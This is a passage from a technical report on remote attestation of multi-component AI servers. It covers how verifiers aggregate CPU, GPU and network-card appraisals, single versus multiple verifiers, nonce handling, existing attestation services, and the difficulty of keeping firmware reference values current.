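Requiring every component to pass is the easiest rule to explain, but it gives the same verdict for a storage card with last month's firmware and a GPU with malicious firmware. It can also give false reassurance, because a component that the operator leaves out isn't in C and so can't fail. If the verifier has a platform composition endorsement, it should use that list of parts instead of C, so that a missing component counts as a failure.

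When the worst finding governs, the relying party can distinguish a warning from a contraindication, but it can't tell from the overall status whether one power supply has a known flaw or all eight GPUs do. Neither draft ranks "none" against the other tiers. An implementer might therefore take the largest of the tiers' numeric codes (0 for none, 2 for affirming, 32 for warning and 96 for contraindicated), but that would ignore the management controller in the example. If the network card were then fixed, the server would become "affirming" with its management controller still unappraised.

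A relying party can avoid some unnecessary failures by requiring only the components it depends on. Voit and colleagues describe a similar rule for the entries in a vector, in which all the mandatory entries must be affirming and none of the disqualifying ones may be contraindicated. If this rule is applied to components, an operator can evade it by withholding evidence. Suppose a network card is on the disqualifying list but not the mandatory one, and the operator knows that its firmware would be contraindicated. Without the card's evidence, the card has no status and can't disqualify the server. Any component whose bad status would matter should therefore be mandatory, or on a list of parts that must appear in the result.

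The rule also gives a misleading verdict if an optional component can affect a required one. For example, a management controller that can install GPU firmware shouldn't be optional just because it never handles the customer's data. A verifier can use the "sourced-data" category to lower a component's score when its input comes from a poorly rated component. But the category covers only data, so it doesn't account for a controller that can change another component's firmware.

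Sending every finding to the relying party preserves the most information, and lets a cloud customer and an inspector apply different standards to the same network card. But "the server passed" then means little unless the relying party also says which policy it used. For example, the code `NVAT_RC_OK` from NVIDIA's attestation software can mean either that the system satisfies the relying party's policy or, if the relying party hasn't set one, that NVIDIA's own overall result is true.

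A relying party also has to write a policy that uses the findings. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running software in protected virtual machines, produces one vector per device. A sample policy in its documentation requires the component `cpu0` to be affirming and its "executables" entry to have a particular value. A policy with only those conditions would accept a server with a contraindicated GPU, even though the token contains that finding.

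### The cost of strictness

Suppose a server has 40 components, each of which passes 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent. If all 40 must pass, the probability that the server fails at any given moment is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039.

In a fleet of 10,000 servers, about 390 would be failing at any moment. If a training job needed 100 servers to pass at once, all of them would pass only 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8% of the time. Most of the failures might have harmless causes, such as an update in progress or a missing reference value. If one server had tampered firmware, the operator would have to find it among hundreds of false alarms.

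Requiring only a CPU and eight GPUs to pass lowers the failure rate to 1 − 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.9%, or about 90 servers. But an operator under pressure to improve its pass rate could also attest fewer components, so pass rates are comparable only between servers that attest the same ones.

To keep the 40-component rule and have only 1% of servers fail, each component would have to pass about 99.975% of the time, a failure rate four times lower. Retrying helps with temporary faults but not with old firmware. If every fault were temporary and the second attempt were independent of the first, only about 15 servers would fail both.

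The independence assumption makes the estimate fairly pessimistic. If each component fails 0.1% of the time, 10 servers in 10,000 fail at any moment when all the failures in a server happen together, compared with 400 when they never overlap. Several servers can also fail for the same reason. A component that passes 99.9% of the time fails for almost nine hours a year, and if one missing reference value caused all those failures, the whole fleet could fail together for those hours and work for the rest of the year.

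The tiers let an operator avoid rejecting every server that isn't perfect. The operator could remove contraindicated servers immediately and give those with warnings a deadline for repairs. This works only if the verifier assigns the tiers sensibly, and a sample token from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA shows how much depends on how they are assigned.

### A sample token with an out-of-date CPU

Kostal and colleagues' profile for Azure virtual machines with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs uses the EAR format. The July 2026 version includes a complete sample token with three components: the CPU's protection (`tdx`), the software in the virtual machine (`cvm_guest`) and one GPU (`gpu_0`). These are the most relevant fields:

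```
overall status           affirming
all components bound     true

tdx                      affirming
  vector                 instance-identity 2, executables 2, hardware 2
  policy                 tdx-default-v1
  platform status        OutOfDate
  advisories             INTEL-SA-01192, INTEL-SA-01245

cvm_guest                affirming
  vector                 configuration 2, executables 2, instance-identity 2
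  secure boot            true
  code signing disabled  true

gpu_0                    affirming
  vector                 configuration 2, executables 2, hardware 2
  matched                FSP, HW config
  unmatched              Fuses, Firmware microcodes
  mismatched             (nothing)
```

The platform status covers the CPU's security-critical firmware and software, and the two Intel security advisories explain why it is out of date. On the GPU, "unmatched" means the verifier found no reference values for that part, while "mismatched" would mean a contradiction.

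Kostal and colleagues currently prefer to report the lowest status of any component as the overall status. All three components are affirming, so the overall status is correctly affirming. The surprising choices are in the vectors.

A hardware score of 32 seems to fit the CPU better than 2, because 32 means genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities. Since the verifier must choose the worst tier that applies, a score of 32 would make the CPU's status, and therefore the overall status, no better than "warning". A policy could still give a 2 if it treats the advisories as irrelevant to this virtual machine, allows operators time to install an update, or uses the hardware score only to show that the CPU is genuine. The token gives the policy's name, `tdx-default-v1`, but not its rules, so a relying party can't tell which of these explanations is right.

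The GPU's scores make sense if the policy fails a measurement only when it contradicts a reference value. This would be consistent with NVIDIA's instruction to ignore measurements without reference values on its GB200 switch trays. But the unmatched parts include firmware, and a score of 2 under "executables" is supposed to mean that the verifier recognised all the code.

The virtual machine's entry has a similar problem. The profile defines "code signing disabled" to mean that the operating system would load unsigned programs. The sample machine runs Debian Linux, and several neighbouring fields describe Windows features, so this field may not mean much here. If it is taken literally, though, a score that covers all the code loaded since boot would be hard to justify.

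A stricter verifier could score the same evidence like this:

| Detail in the token | Sample's score | Possible stricter score | Effect on the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU platform out of date, two advisories | hardware 2 | hardware 32 | Warning |
| Virtual machine allows unsigned programs | executables 2 | executables 3, if the verifier checked only the boot process | Still affirming |
| No reference values for GPU firmware | executables 2 | executables 33 | Warning |
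| No reference values for GPU fuses | configuration 2 | configuration 36 | Warning |

The sample is illustrative and contains other inconsistencies, so it does not establish that Azure's verifier accepts out-of-date CPUs. It was issued in October 2022, but its validity period starts in December 2025. The GPU's model field decodes to "GH100", while its measurements carry labels for the newer GB100. Even so, the example shows that a properly signed token can have an affirming status and contain details that many relying parties would want to question.

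The relying party therefore needs the details as well as the verdict. If it receives only "affirming", it cannot apply a stricter rule, such as refusing any CPU whose platform status is "OutOfDate". With the full token, it can apply that rule, or look up the two advisories and decide whether they affect its work. The token also records which version of Intel's reference data the verifier used, so the relying party can check whether the judgment relied on old data.

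A policy identifier is more useful if it is tied to the policy's exact contents. A verifier's operator could change the rules behind a name such as `tdx-default-v1` without changing the name. One of the virtual machine's policy identifiers appears to contain a hash, which would let someone with a copy of the policy check that the verifier used that policy.

The details can be in separate tokens from the overall verdict. NVIDIA's verification services return one overall token and a separate token for each device. The overall token contains digests of the device claims, so substituting different details would cause a mismatch. Fossati and colleagues also allow the verifier to include the original evidence, so that an auditor or a second verifier can repeat the appraisal. They recommend making the inclusion of raw evidence optional because it can identify the machine.

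Software that reads the token has to support Kostal and colleagues' profile as well as the general format. The claim that records whether all the components are bound together belongs to that profile. Fossati and colleagues require receivers to ignore any claim they don't recognise, so software that supports only the general format would ignore this one, even if its value were "false".

### What the profile assumes

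Kostal and colleagues designed the profile for a relying party that wants to send a secret to a protected virtual machine. If the relying party accepts the token, it encrypts the secret with a temporary public key from the token, and only the virtual machine should be able to decrypt it. Under the profile's "all-or-nothing" rule, the relying party should release the secret only if every component in the token is trusted and bound to the others. The profile isn't designed to represent partial trust or to trace which components a particular job's data will reach.

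The profile assumes that the virtual machine's CPU and GPUs stay the same from deployment onwards. If someone could add a GPU while the machine was running, the new GPU might receive secrets without ever having been appraised. The profile therefore requires the platform to block such changes. The result describes the machine only as it was when it produced the evidence, and any later change requires a full new attestation. The sample token is valid for eight hours, so a relying party that accepts it near the end of that period depends heavily on the assumption that the hardware has not changed.

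The profile also assumes that each GPU doesn't disclose the secrets it receives, and that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink. This is a serious restriction for AI work, because developers commonly split a model that is too large for one GPU across several, which then exchange intermediate results over NVLink. If those results are confidential, the job falls outside the profile's trust model, even if every GPU has an affirming status.

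The profile defines no claims for network cards, management controllers or switches. Leaving out the network card is reasonable if the virtual machine encrypts everything it sends, and the ban on sharing data over NVLink gives the profile less reason to cover the switches. NVIDIA's local and remote verifiers can appraise NVSwitches, though, and the company's *nvSwitch Claims* lists the results they produce, including an overall pass or fail. The general EAR format could carry an appraisal of each switch and network card alongside the CPU's and GPU's, but someone would still have to define the claims and decide which of those components must pass.

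## Should one verifier judge the whole server, or several?

A relying party wants one answer about a server, but the information needed to reach it is held by several companies. Intel knows which versions of its TDX module have flaws, and NVIDIA knows which GPU firmware it has released. Either one verifier needs enough information about every component to judge the whole server, or several verifiers have to divide the work.

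### The case for several verifiers

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working-group draft from May, argues that a single verifier will rarely be able to judge every component. A verifier needs reference values, endorsements and a policy for each kind of component, and the mix of components keeps changing, as it might when a data centre adds thousands of new FPGAs. Extending one verifier to cover every new part may cost too much, and perhaps no company has both the knowledge and the willingness to take responsibility for all the parts.

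Using several verifiers can also keep information private. A manufacturer may not want to show its reference values, or when it adds and retires them, to a verifier that another company runs. A verifier's owner may also want to keep its appraisal policy private. If each company runs its own verifier, it can share its findings without revealing this information. Dividing the evidence can also protect the server's operator, because no single verifier has to see the machine's full configuration.

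Each new platform that a verifier supports also adds a security risk, because it requires more code that reads input an attacker may have written (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, *TrustMee*, 2026). In existing verifiers such as Veraison and Trustee (from the Confidential Containers project), the code for each platform runs as an ordinary plugin without isolation. A bug in the plugin for an obscure accelerator could therefore let an attacker falsify results for every CPU and GPU that the verifier judges.

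### The case for one verifier

Even if the CPU's verifier and the GPU's verifier both return a pass, someone still has to check that the two parts belong together and that nothing is missing before accepting the server. Richardson and colleagues use "verifier le petit" for the role that examines a component's evidence and "verifier le grand" for the role that examines how the components are arranged and related. A GPU maker's verifier can examine each GPU's evidence well, but it can't detect that a server with seven good GPUs should have eight.

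With a single verifier, the relying party also has fewer organisations to trust. Suppose three verifiers each judge a different component, and an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each one, independently. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and one compromised verifier may be enough to get a bad component accepted.

Adding verifiers lowers the risk of compromise if they repeat each other's work instead of dividing it. If two verifiers both judge the same GPU and both must approve, the attacker has to compromise both, which has a probability of 0.01². Phala, a company that hosts AI models in protected virtual machines, describes a similar "double-check" in which it verifies evidence locally and also gets Intel's appraisal. But two verifiers that use the same manufacturer's reference values aren't independent, because one wrong value would cause errors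 in both.

The two approaches are mostly compatible. Several verifiers can judge the components, as long as one of them is also responsible for judging the whole server and has the list of parts it needs to do so.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose another compromise, in which one verifier runs checking code from several vendors. The evidence identifies a small program that can check it, written in WebAssembly, a portable format for code that runs in a sandbox. The verifier downloads the program, hashes it, runs it in the sandbox and applies its own policy to the output. The signed result includes the program's hash and, if available, its signer's key. An attacker could supply a program that approves everything, so the policy has to accept only known programs or signers.

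They built this for AMD's SEV-SNP and for Intel's TDX and SGX (an older technology that protects single programs), but not for GPUs. Once the programs had loaded, checking Intel's evidence took about as long as in Trustee, and checking AMD's took less than 3 milliseconds longer. The sandbox stops a faulty program from affecting other platforms' results, but Sadri Sinaki and colleagues still assume that each approved program interprets its own platform's evidence correctly. So a GPU maker that wrote the program for its GPUs would still decide much of the outcome. The design also doesn't help a manufacturer that wants to hide its reference values, because the central verifier makes the comparison.

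### Three ways to divide the work

Deshpande and colleagues describe three patterns. Here they are for a server with a CPU, a GPU and a network card:

```
Hierarchical
  evidence   server -> lead verifier -> CPU, GPU and card verifiers
  results    lead verifier <- CPU, GPU and card verifiers

Cascaded
  evidence   server -> CPU verifier -> GPU verifier -> card verifier
  results    CPU verifier <- GPU verifier <- card verifier

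Hybrid
  evidence   server -> CPU verifier -> second lead verifier

-> GPU and card verifiers
  results    return by the same route
```

In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier receives all the server's evidence, either directly or through the relying party. If the whole set is signed, the lead verifier checks that signature and stops if it is invalid. It then splits the evidence by component and sends each piece to the matching verifier. Each component verifier returns a signed partial result. The lead verifier checks these signatures, combines the results, applies any policy of its own and issues the final result. It is also responsible for freshness, so it passes the nonce to the component verifiers and gets it back with their results.

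Some components, such as AMD's MA35D accelerator, don't sign their measurements. The lead verifier must sign that evidence itself before sending it to the component verifier. The component verifier can confirm that the evidence came from the lead verifier, but not that the component produced it.

In the cascaded pattern, the first verifier checks the nonce, judges the components it knows about, and forwards all the evidence to the next verifier along with its partial result. Each verifier adds a partial result in the same way. The last one combines them and sends the result back along the chain to the first verifier, which adds the final signature and sends it to the server or the relying party. The nonce travels with the evidence and results throughout.

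The hybrid pattern combines these two and has the risks of both. One verifier in a chain acts as the lead verifier for the ones after it.

| Compromised verifier | What an attacker could do with it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lead verifier | Approve a bad server, misreport partial results, leak all the evidence | Audit logs; component verifiers' signatures, if the relying party receives them |
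| Component verifier under a lead verifier | Approve a bad component or reject a good one, leak that component's evidence | It has authority over only one component |
| Any verifier in a chain | The same for its own components, and also block or delay the appraisal or leak evidence about the others | Signatures on the evidence and on each partial result; encryption of each component's evidence for its own verifier |

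Deshpande and colleagues require protected connections between verifiers and recommend that verifiers attest to each other before exchanging evidence. They describe the system as resilient provided that nobody compromises the signing keys. That condition may not be enough, because an attacker who controls a verifier may be able to make it sign false results without stealing its key.

The hierarchical pattern seems the better fit for an AI server because a network card's verifier receives only the card's evidence, and one party is clearly responsible for the verdict. However, the lead verifier becomes a single point of failure. A relying party can reduce this risk by asking for the signed partial results as well as the combined result.

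### Where appraisal can happen

The patterns above assume that the verifiers are outside the server, but they can also be inside it. Richardson and colleagues sort composite attesters into numbered but unranked classes, which differ mainly in where each component is judged.

| Class | Who judges a component | What the lead verifier receives about it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The remote verifier | Measurements that the host took |
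| 1 | The remote verifier | The component's own signed evidence |
| 2 | A verifier inside the server | That verifier's result, within the server's evidence |
| 3B | The component's verifier, at the lead verifier's request | The component's evidence from the server, and a result from the component's verifier |
| 3P | The component's verifier, at the server's request | A result, within the server's evidence |
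| 4 | The remote verifier | Evidence about one target from two attesting parts, such as a CPU and a TPM |
| 5 | A mixture | A mixture |

The letters B and P stand for the background-check and passport models. Class 3B closely matches the hierarchical pattern. In Class 3P, the server itself takes the GPU's evidence to the GPU's verifier and includes the result in its own evidence. Most real AI servers would probably fall into Class 5, because their components attest in different ways and operators replace those components over time.

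A verifier inside the server (Class 2) can work without connecting to an outside service, but the operator may be able to tamper with it. NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* recommends running the company's local verifier only in a protected environment connected to the GPU, or as part of a remote service in a secure cloud, because elsewhere someone with high privileges on the host could alter the verification. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a version of the company's GPU container software that runs the local verifier inside the protected virtual machine before any containers start. In the version that NVIDIA's *Early Access* describes, the virtual machine sends its evidence to Trustee instead.

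Richardson and colleagues suggest that the server's evidence could include a measurement of the local verifier, so that the remote verifier can check which program made the judgment. The remote verifier would also need to check which reference values and policy that program used, because a genuine verifier with a year-old list of firmware hashes could approve a card it should reject.

Richardson and colleagues call attestation "stacked" when one verifier's result becomes part of the evidence for another. In Class 3P, the lead verifier must decide whether to trust the verifier that produced the result, and check that the component is properly attached to the server and that the number of components is right.

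### Conflicting nonces

A verifier can rely on a nonce because it generated the number itself. This causes a conflict when there are several verifiers, since a component normally signs one verifier's nonce at a time. If the CPU's verifier generates nonce *a* and the GPU's verifier generates nonce *b*, each can check that its own evidence is fresh, but the two reports would fail the checks on Sun and colleagues' bundle, which require the same nonce throughout.

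If every component signs *a* instead, the GPU's verifier has to trust that the CPU's verifier chose *a* recently. Richardson and colleagues want a shared nonce to be signed, but the signature would identify who chose the nonce without showing when.

Separate nonces cause a different problem when a verifier's results serve as evidence. Suppose NVIDIA's verifier approves a GPU at 9:00, someone changes its firmware at 9:30, and the server attests at 10:00. The server can sign a new nonce together with the 9:00 GPU result, and the signature will be valid even though the result is out of date.

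A possible solution, which neither draft proposes, is for each verifier to contribute a random number. The components would all sign

n = SHA-256(n₁ ‖ n₂ ‖ n₃),

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ come from the three verifiers. Each verifier could recompute n and confirm that it includes its own number, so none would have to trust another's choice. The drawback is an extra step, because every verifier has to respond before the components can start signing.

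Kostal and colleagues' result format can handle either approach. If all the components signed the same nonce, the verifier can repeat it at the top of the token. Otherwise, each component's appraisal can include its own nonce. Their sample token has no shared evidence nonce, and the GPU's appraisal has its own.

### Services in use

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service judges NVIDIA's own devices. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, it has supported H100 GPUs since July 2023 and the newer Blackwell GPUs since January 2025. It added NVSwitches in an early-access version in August 2024. The release history, whose latest entry is from August 2025, doesn't mention network cards. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes support for other kinds of device as a future feature.

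Intel Trust Authority judges evidence from Intel's TDX and SGX and from TPMs. It began offering H100 attestation to all customers in September 2024 (Intel, 2025), and by June 2026 it also supported the B200, a Blackwell GPU. For a combined request, Intel judges the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, for up to eight GPUs at a time. It checks the certificate on NVIDIA's token and copies the findings into its own token. In Intel's sample token, NVIDIA's findings appear as ordinary fields without NVIDIA's signature, so the relying party depends on Intel to have copied them correctly.

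This makes Intel's service depend on NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, even if the CPU's evidence is valid. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the client then has to start again. If each service were available 99.9% of the time and their failures never overlapped, combined tokens would be unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with one service.

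Intel can also use a local GPU verifier, so it doesn't have to call NVIDIA live for a verdict. The local verifier still gets its reference manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA, and any GPU verifier depends on NVIDIA in much the same way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes a verifier that checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate in the GPU's chain, then fetches NVIDIA's manifests for the driver firmware and VBIOS.

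Customers can run Trustee themselves, but by default Trustee also uses NVIDIA's remote service for GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* describes a commercial version that forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA and applies the customer's policy to the response. The chapter also describes a local mode, in which the customer loads the expected GPU hashes and needs no connection to NVIDIA, but version 1.12 of Red Hat's container software doesn't support it. Red Hat offers GPU attestation only as a preview and advises against using it in production.

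The large cloud companies also run verifiers. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, Google's service covers only virtual machines that use AMD's SEV, and GPU attestation is a separate process. Microsoft Azure Attestation can judge TDX virtual machines, and an IETF draft includes sample tokens from Microsoft's and Intel's services. Kostal and colleagues' profile would add GPUs to such tokens. The sample contains a nonce labelled "MaaSandbox", which suggests that Microsoft has tried the format in a test environment, but not that customers can already get these tokens.

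| Service | Who runs it | CPU evidence | GPU evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA | No | Judges it directly |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | TDX and SGX; AMD's SEV-SNP on Azure in preview in May 2025 | Forwards it to NVIDIA, or uses a local verifier with NVIDIA's manifests |
| Red Hat build of Trustee | The customer | TDX and SEV-SNP | Forwards it to NVIDIA, in preview |
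| Google Cloud Attestation | Google | AMD's SEV | Separate process |
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | Microsoft | TDX | Draft format with Intel and NVIDIA |

So a customer can choose between verifiers for the CPU, but has much less choice for the GPU. Even Kostal and colleagues' common format, which they designed to work with different verifiers, defines the GPU's status as the status reported in a token from NVIDIA's verifier.

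### When the vendor judges its own device

NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. Its attestation service is independent of the cloud company that operates the server, which is what many customers care about, but not of NVIDIA itself, which makes the GPU, publishes the GPU's reference values, reports whether its certificates are still valid and judges the evidence.

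Using an outside verifier would still require trusting NVIDIA, because the company designs the GPU's root of trust and certifies the GPU's keys. If NVIDIA signed malicious firmware and published the hash as a reference value, every verifier that relied on NVIDIA's manifests would accept that firmware.

An outside verifier can provide a check on how NVIDIA compares the evidence, and some control over the rules. Until December 2024, for example, NVIDIA's service could pass a GPU with a pre-release driver, even though the certificate on the driver's manifest was on hold. NVIDIA then changed the rule so that these drivers fail unless the client asks to allow them. The new rule is stricter and probably better, but the same GPU with the same firmware could pass one day and fail the next because its manufacturer changed the rule.

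A vendor can also close its verifier. Intel shut down an older attestation service for SGX in April 2025 and told users to move to alternatives. A vendor can also learn who uses its hardware by running the service. NVIDIA, for example, collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs it checks, though it promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them.

Intel presents its Trust Authority service as a neutral third party because the service is separate from the cloud companies. NEAR AI, which runs AI models in protected virtual machines, added the service for that reason, after acknowledging that its main verification path had run through NEAR AI itself. Using Trust Authority works well against a dishonest cloud operator, but it doesn't help someone who doubts Intel, because Intel makes the CPU that the service judges.

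Another reply is that the verifier can attest to itself. NVIDIA runs its service in an attested enclave, a protected area of memory. Intel offers an audit report for each token, with evidence that the programs that produced the token ran inside SGX enclaves and matched Intel's expected measurements. This would help detect an intruder or employee who had altered the service. But both SGX and the expected measurements come from Intel, so the report can't show whether Intel's rules are sound.

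Customers can also take over part of the job. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* assigns policy and key release to a separate software provider, and lets the customer keep a local copy of NVIDIA's manifests and certificate data. The local copy protects against outages, but the verifier won't detect new revocations by NVIDIA until the customer updates it.

Standards writers mostly leave this choice to the relying party. Deshpande and colleagues describe today's mix as verifiers from component manufacturers, verifiers from integrators, and locally controlled verifiers close to the machine they judge. They don't require any of these to be independent of the device's maker. A relying party that wants a second opinion on a GPU could keep the original evidence and have another organisation repeat the comparison with NVIDIA's reference values. If the results matched,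 that would be good evidence that NVIDIA had applied those values correctly, but it wouldn't test the values themselves.

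## Why is it hard to keep reference measurements current across firmware versions?

A verifier can recognise a firmware release only if it already has that release's reference values. So for every update, the operator has to install the new firmware on the servers, and someone has to get the matching reference values to every verifier that checks those servers. If the values arrive late, or describe a slightly different build, good firmware fails the comparison. An AI server has many components from several makers, so this can happen often.

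### One update, from the build to the verifier

Suppose NVIDIA fixes a flaw in a GPU's VBIOS. The fix reaches a verifier roughly like this:

1. NVIDIA builds the new VBIOS. NVIDIA generates the reference manifest, the signed file of expected values, as part of the same build.
2. NVIDIA puts the manifest on its online manifest service.
3. The server maker gets the VBIOS, tests it and passes it on to customers.
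4. The operator installs it, probably on a few servers at a time.
5. A verifier reads the VBIOS version from a GPU's evidence and asks the service for the manifest for that version.
6. The verifier checks the manifest's signature and certificate, then compares the measurements.

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists what can go wrong in the last two steps, and NVIDIA's guide to its Python software adds revocation:

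| Problem | What NVIDIA advises |
|---|---|
| The service has no manifest for this version | Check that confidential computing supports the version. If the lookup still fails, don't use that version, and report it |
| The manifest is malformed or altered | Check the installed versions, and check that nobody changed the manifest in transit |
| The manifest's certificate has expired | Update to a newer version with a valid certificate |
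| NVIDIA has revoked the manifest's certificate | Switch to a version whose certificate is still good |
| The measurements don't match | Reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If it still fails, stop using the GPU and report it |

Only the last of these failures comes from comparing the GPU's measurements with reference values. The others are problems with the manifest. An operator can tell the two kinds apart because NVIDIA's verifier reports separately whether it fetched each manifest and whether the measurements matched. An operator who sees only "fail" might take a GPU out of service because a manifest was missing.

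Operators can't always go back to the previous firmware when the manifest for a new version is missing. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use the company's secure AI features on HGX Hopper, a board with several Hopper GPUs, can't go back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. An operator who installs 1.8.0 before the verifier has the reference values for that version can only wait for them or update again.

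The server maker can also cause a delay in step 3. In the forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a user couldn't set up confidential computing because the guide required VBIOS 96.00.68.00.00 or later and the GPU had 96.00.30.00.01. Another poster had the same old version and eventually got the new one from their vendor. Even if NVIDIA publishes a manifest promptly, such users could still have firmware that doesn't qualify.

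The verifier's own software needs maintenance too. In August 2025 NVIDIA changed how clients identify themselves to its certificate-status service. The change was incompatible with older clients, and NVIDIA's nvTrust software supported the new method only from version 2.6.2. A verifier could therefore lose access to certificate checks even if the servers it judged had not changed.

Short delays add up across components. Suppose six component types each get a release every three months, the operator installs each one immediately, and the reference values reach the verifier two days later. If the gaps never overlap, some part of the server has no usable reference value on 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 days a year. The operator could wait for the values before installing each release, but would run firmware with known flaws for two more days each time. Operators have a reason to put off security updates if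 the verifier accepts old releases but rejects ones it doesn't recognise.

### New requirements for old firmware

Firmware can also start failing attestation when nobody has changed it. If a manifest's certificate expires overnight, a GPU that passed one day can fail the next with exactly the same measurements. NVIDIA advises installing a newer version in that case, which means repeating the whole process only because a certificate expired.

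A long certificate lifetime avoids frequent expiry but prolongs the risk from a stolen signing key. In April 2025 the IETF's attestation working group examined a manifest for the ConnectX-7 network card and found that its signing certificate runs from January 2025 to the end of 2039. If someone stole the signing key, the certificate would stay valid until then unless NVIDIA revoked it and verifiers checked for the revocation.

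Security version numbers have a similar effect. Suppose Intel fixes a flaw in the CPU's protected-mode software and raises the minimum version from 5 to 6. A CPU that still reports 5 then becomes out of date. The CPU in Kostal and colleagues' sample token has this "OutOfDate" status. The operator often needs a BIOS update from the server maker to clear it, so the CPU may stay out of date until the maker tests and releases one.

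On AMD's chips, a firmware update can also change the signing key, and the verifier then needs a certificate for the new key before it can check reports signed with it.

### The arithmetic of combinations

The number of reference values depends on whether the verifier compares each component separately or uses one measurement for the whole platform. If component type i has nᵢ supported firmware versions, separate manifests need n₁ + n₂ + … entries. A single hash over the whole platform needs n₁ × n₂ × … entries, because its value is different for every combination of versions.

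| Supported versions | Separate manifests | One platform measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Six types, four versions each | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4⁶ = 4,096 |
| One type gets a fifth version | 25 | 5 × 4⁵ = 5,120 |
| All six types get a fifth version | 30 | 5⁶ = 15,625 |

One new network card release adds one separate manifest, or 1,024 platform values.

The upper limit is 4,096, but a disciplined operator would meet far fewer combinations. If the server maker ships four complete packages and every server runs one of them, only four combinations occur once the updates have finished. During an update from one package to the next, a server runs a mixture of the two. If all six components change and the operator always updates them in the same order, each of the three updates adds five mixtures, for a total of 4 + 3 × 5 = 19 combinations. If the order varies, each update can add 2⁶ − 2 = 62 mixtures, for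 a total of 190.

Separate manifests are much easier to maintain, but a verifier that uses them accepts all 4,096 combinations, including untested ones. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix lists supported combinations of VBIOS, driver and confidential-computing mode. For one mode, Protected PCIe, it also specifies HGX Hopper firmware 1.7.0, because with 1.6.0 the GPU might drop off the bus during boot. A verifier that checked each component only against that component's manifest wouldn't catch this reliability problem. Anyone who wants to exclude bad combinations still has to write rules for them.

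Even 24 may be too low. The ConnectX-7 manifest that the IETF group examined has this identifier:

```
NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA
```

A ConnectX-7 manifest contains the card's part number as well as the firmware version. A fleet with three part numbers and four firmware versions could therefore need 12 manifests, even if its inventory lists the cards as one component type.

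### Three packages and three manifests

The combination problem is moderate for the switch tray of NVIDIA's GB200 rack. The tray's firmware comes in three update packages, and NVIDIA publishes a CoRIM for each. The management controller's package always includes an image for the FPGA, the tray's reprogrammable chip, and its CoRIM has one module tag for the controller and another for the FPGA.

If the old and new packages contain different FPGA firmware, an operator who updates the management controller therefore has to update the FPGA too. Otherwise, the controller will match the new CoRIM but the FPGA will match only the old one, and a verifier that has loaded only the new CoRIM will fail the FPGA.

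A similar problem arises with the tray's two NVSwitches, which share one module tag. During an update, one switch may have the new firmware while the other still has the old. A verifier with only the new tag rejects the switch that still has the old firmware. Keeping the old tag as well lets both switches pass, but the verifier then needs an extra rule to detect an update that the operator never finishes.

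Each module tag also combines two pieces of firmware. As NVIDIA explains, the external root of trust measures both itself and the component it protects, so an update to either changes the evidence. If an operator installs new root-of-trust firmware beside the CPU but keeps the old BIOS, the evidence contains a new hash for the root of trust and an old one for the BIOS. Even if both are genuine and supported, the evidence matches only if NVIDIA has published that pair.

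The paired copies in flash cause mismatches within a single component, because NVIDIA gives the active copy and the spare the same reference value. This is what the verifier would find as a component moves from release A to release B, assuming that the root of trust has refreshed its stored hashes:

| Moment | Running firmware (entry 62) | Active copy (entry 9) | Spare copy (entry 10) | Which release's values match? |
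|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | A | A | A | A |
| New image written to the spare slot | A | A | B | Neither |
| After the restart | B | B | A | Neither |
| After the background copy | B | B | B | B |

In the two middle rows, every hash is on one of NVIDIA's lists, but a reference value triple has to match as a whole. The mixture before the restart can last longer than the background copy, because the operator may install everything before restarting. The manual for NVOS, the tray's operating system, gives NVIDIA's recommended order and estimated times:

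| Step | Part | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Management controller | 12 minutes |
| 2 | FPGA | 2 minutes |
| 3 | External root of trust | 15 seconds |
| 4 | Small logic chips (CPLDs) | 10 minutes |
| 5 | BIOS | 4 minutes |
| 6 | NVOS, including the switch firmware | 10 minutes |

The steps add up to about 38 minutes. The management controller is updated first, so its two flash copies could differ for about 26 minutes before the restart. NVIDIA tells operators to plan a maintenance window, and a verifier given the times of that window could reasonably ignore failures during it. But an operator who deliberately kept a flawed image in the spare slot would produce the same evidence as one whose background copy hadn't finished.

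Not every release updates every part, but a new version of NVOS tries to update the switch firmware automatically, so an administrator who means only to upgrade the operating system may also change the switches' measurements.

### Layouts that depend on the firmware version

New firmware can change which measurements a component returns, as well as their values. NVIDIA describes three layouts for the ConnectX-7:

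| Entry | Layout 1.0.0, from firmware 28.38 | Layout 1.1.0, releases after April 2025 | Layout 1.2.0, future releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of the chip's security settings | Same | Same |
| 2 to 5 | Hashes of firmware and of a list of hashes | Same | Same |
| 6 | | Layout version | Layout version |
| 7 | | Device identifier | Debug token status |
| 8 | | | Device identifier |

Suppose a verifier's policy requires entry 7 to be all zeros, which in layout 1.2.0 means that nobody has used a debug token. A card with layout 1.1.0 would fail because its entry 7 holds the device identifier. The verifier should read the layout version from entry 6 first, but layout 1.0.0 has no entry 6.

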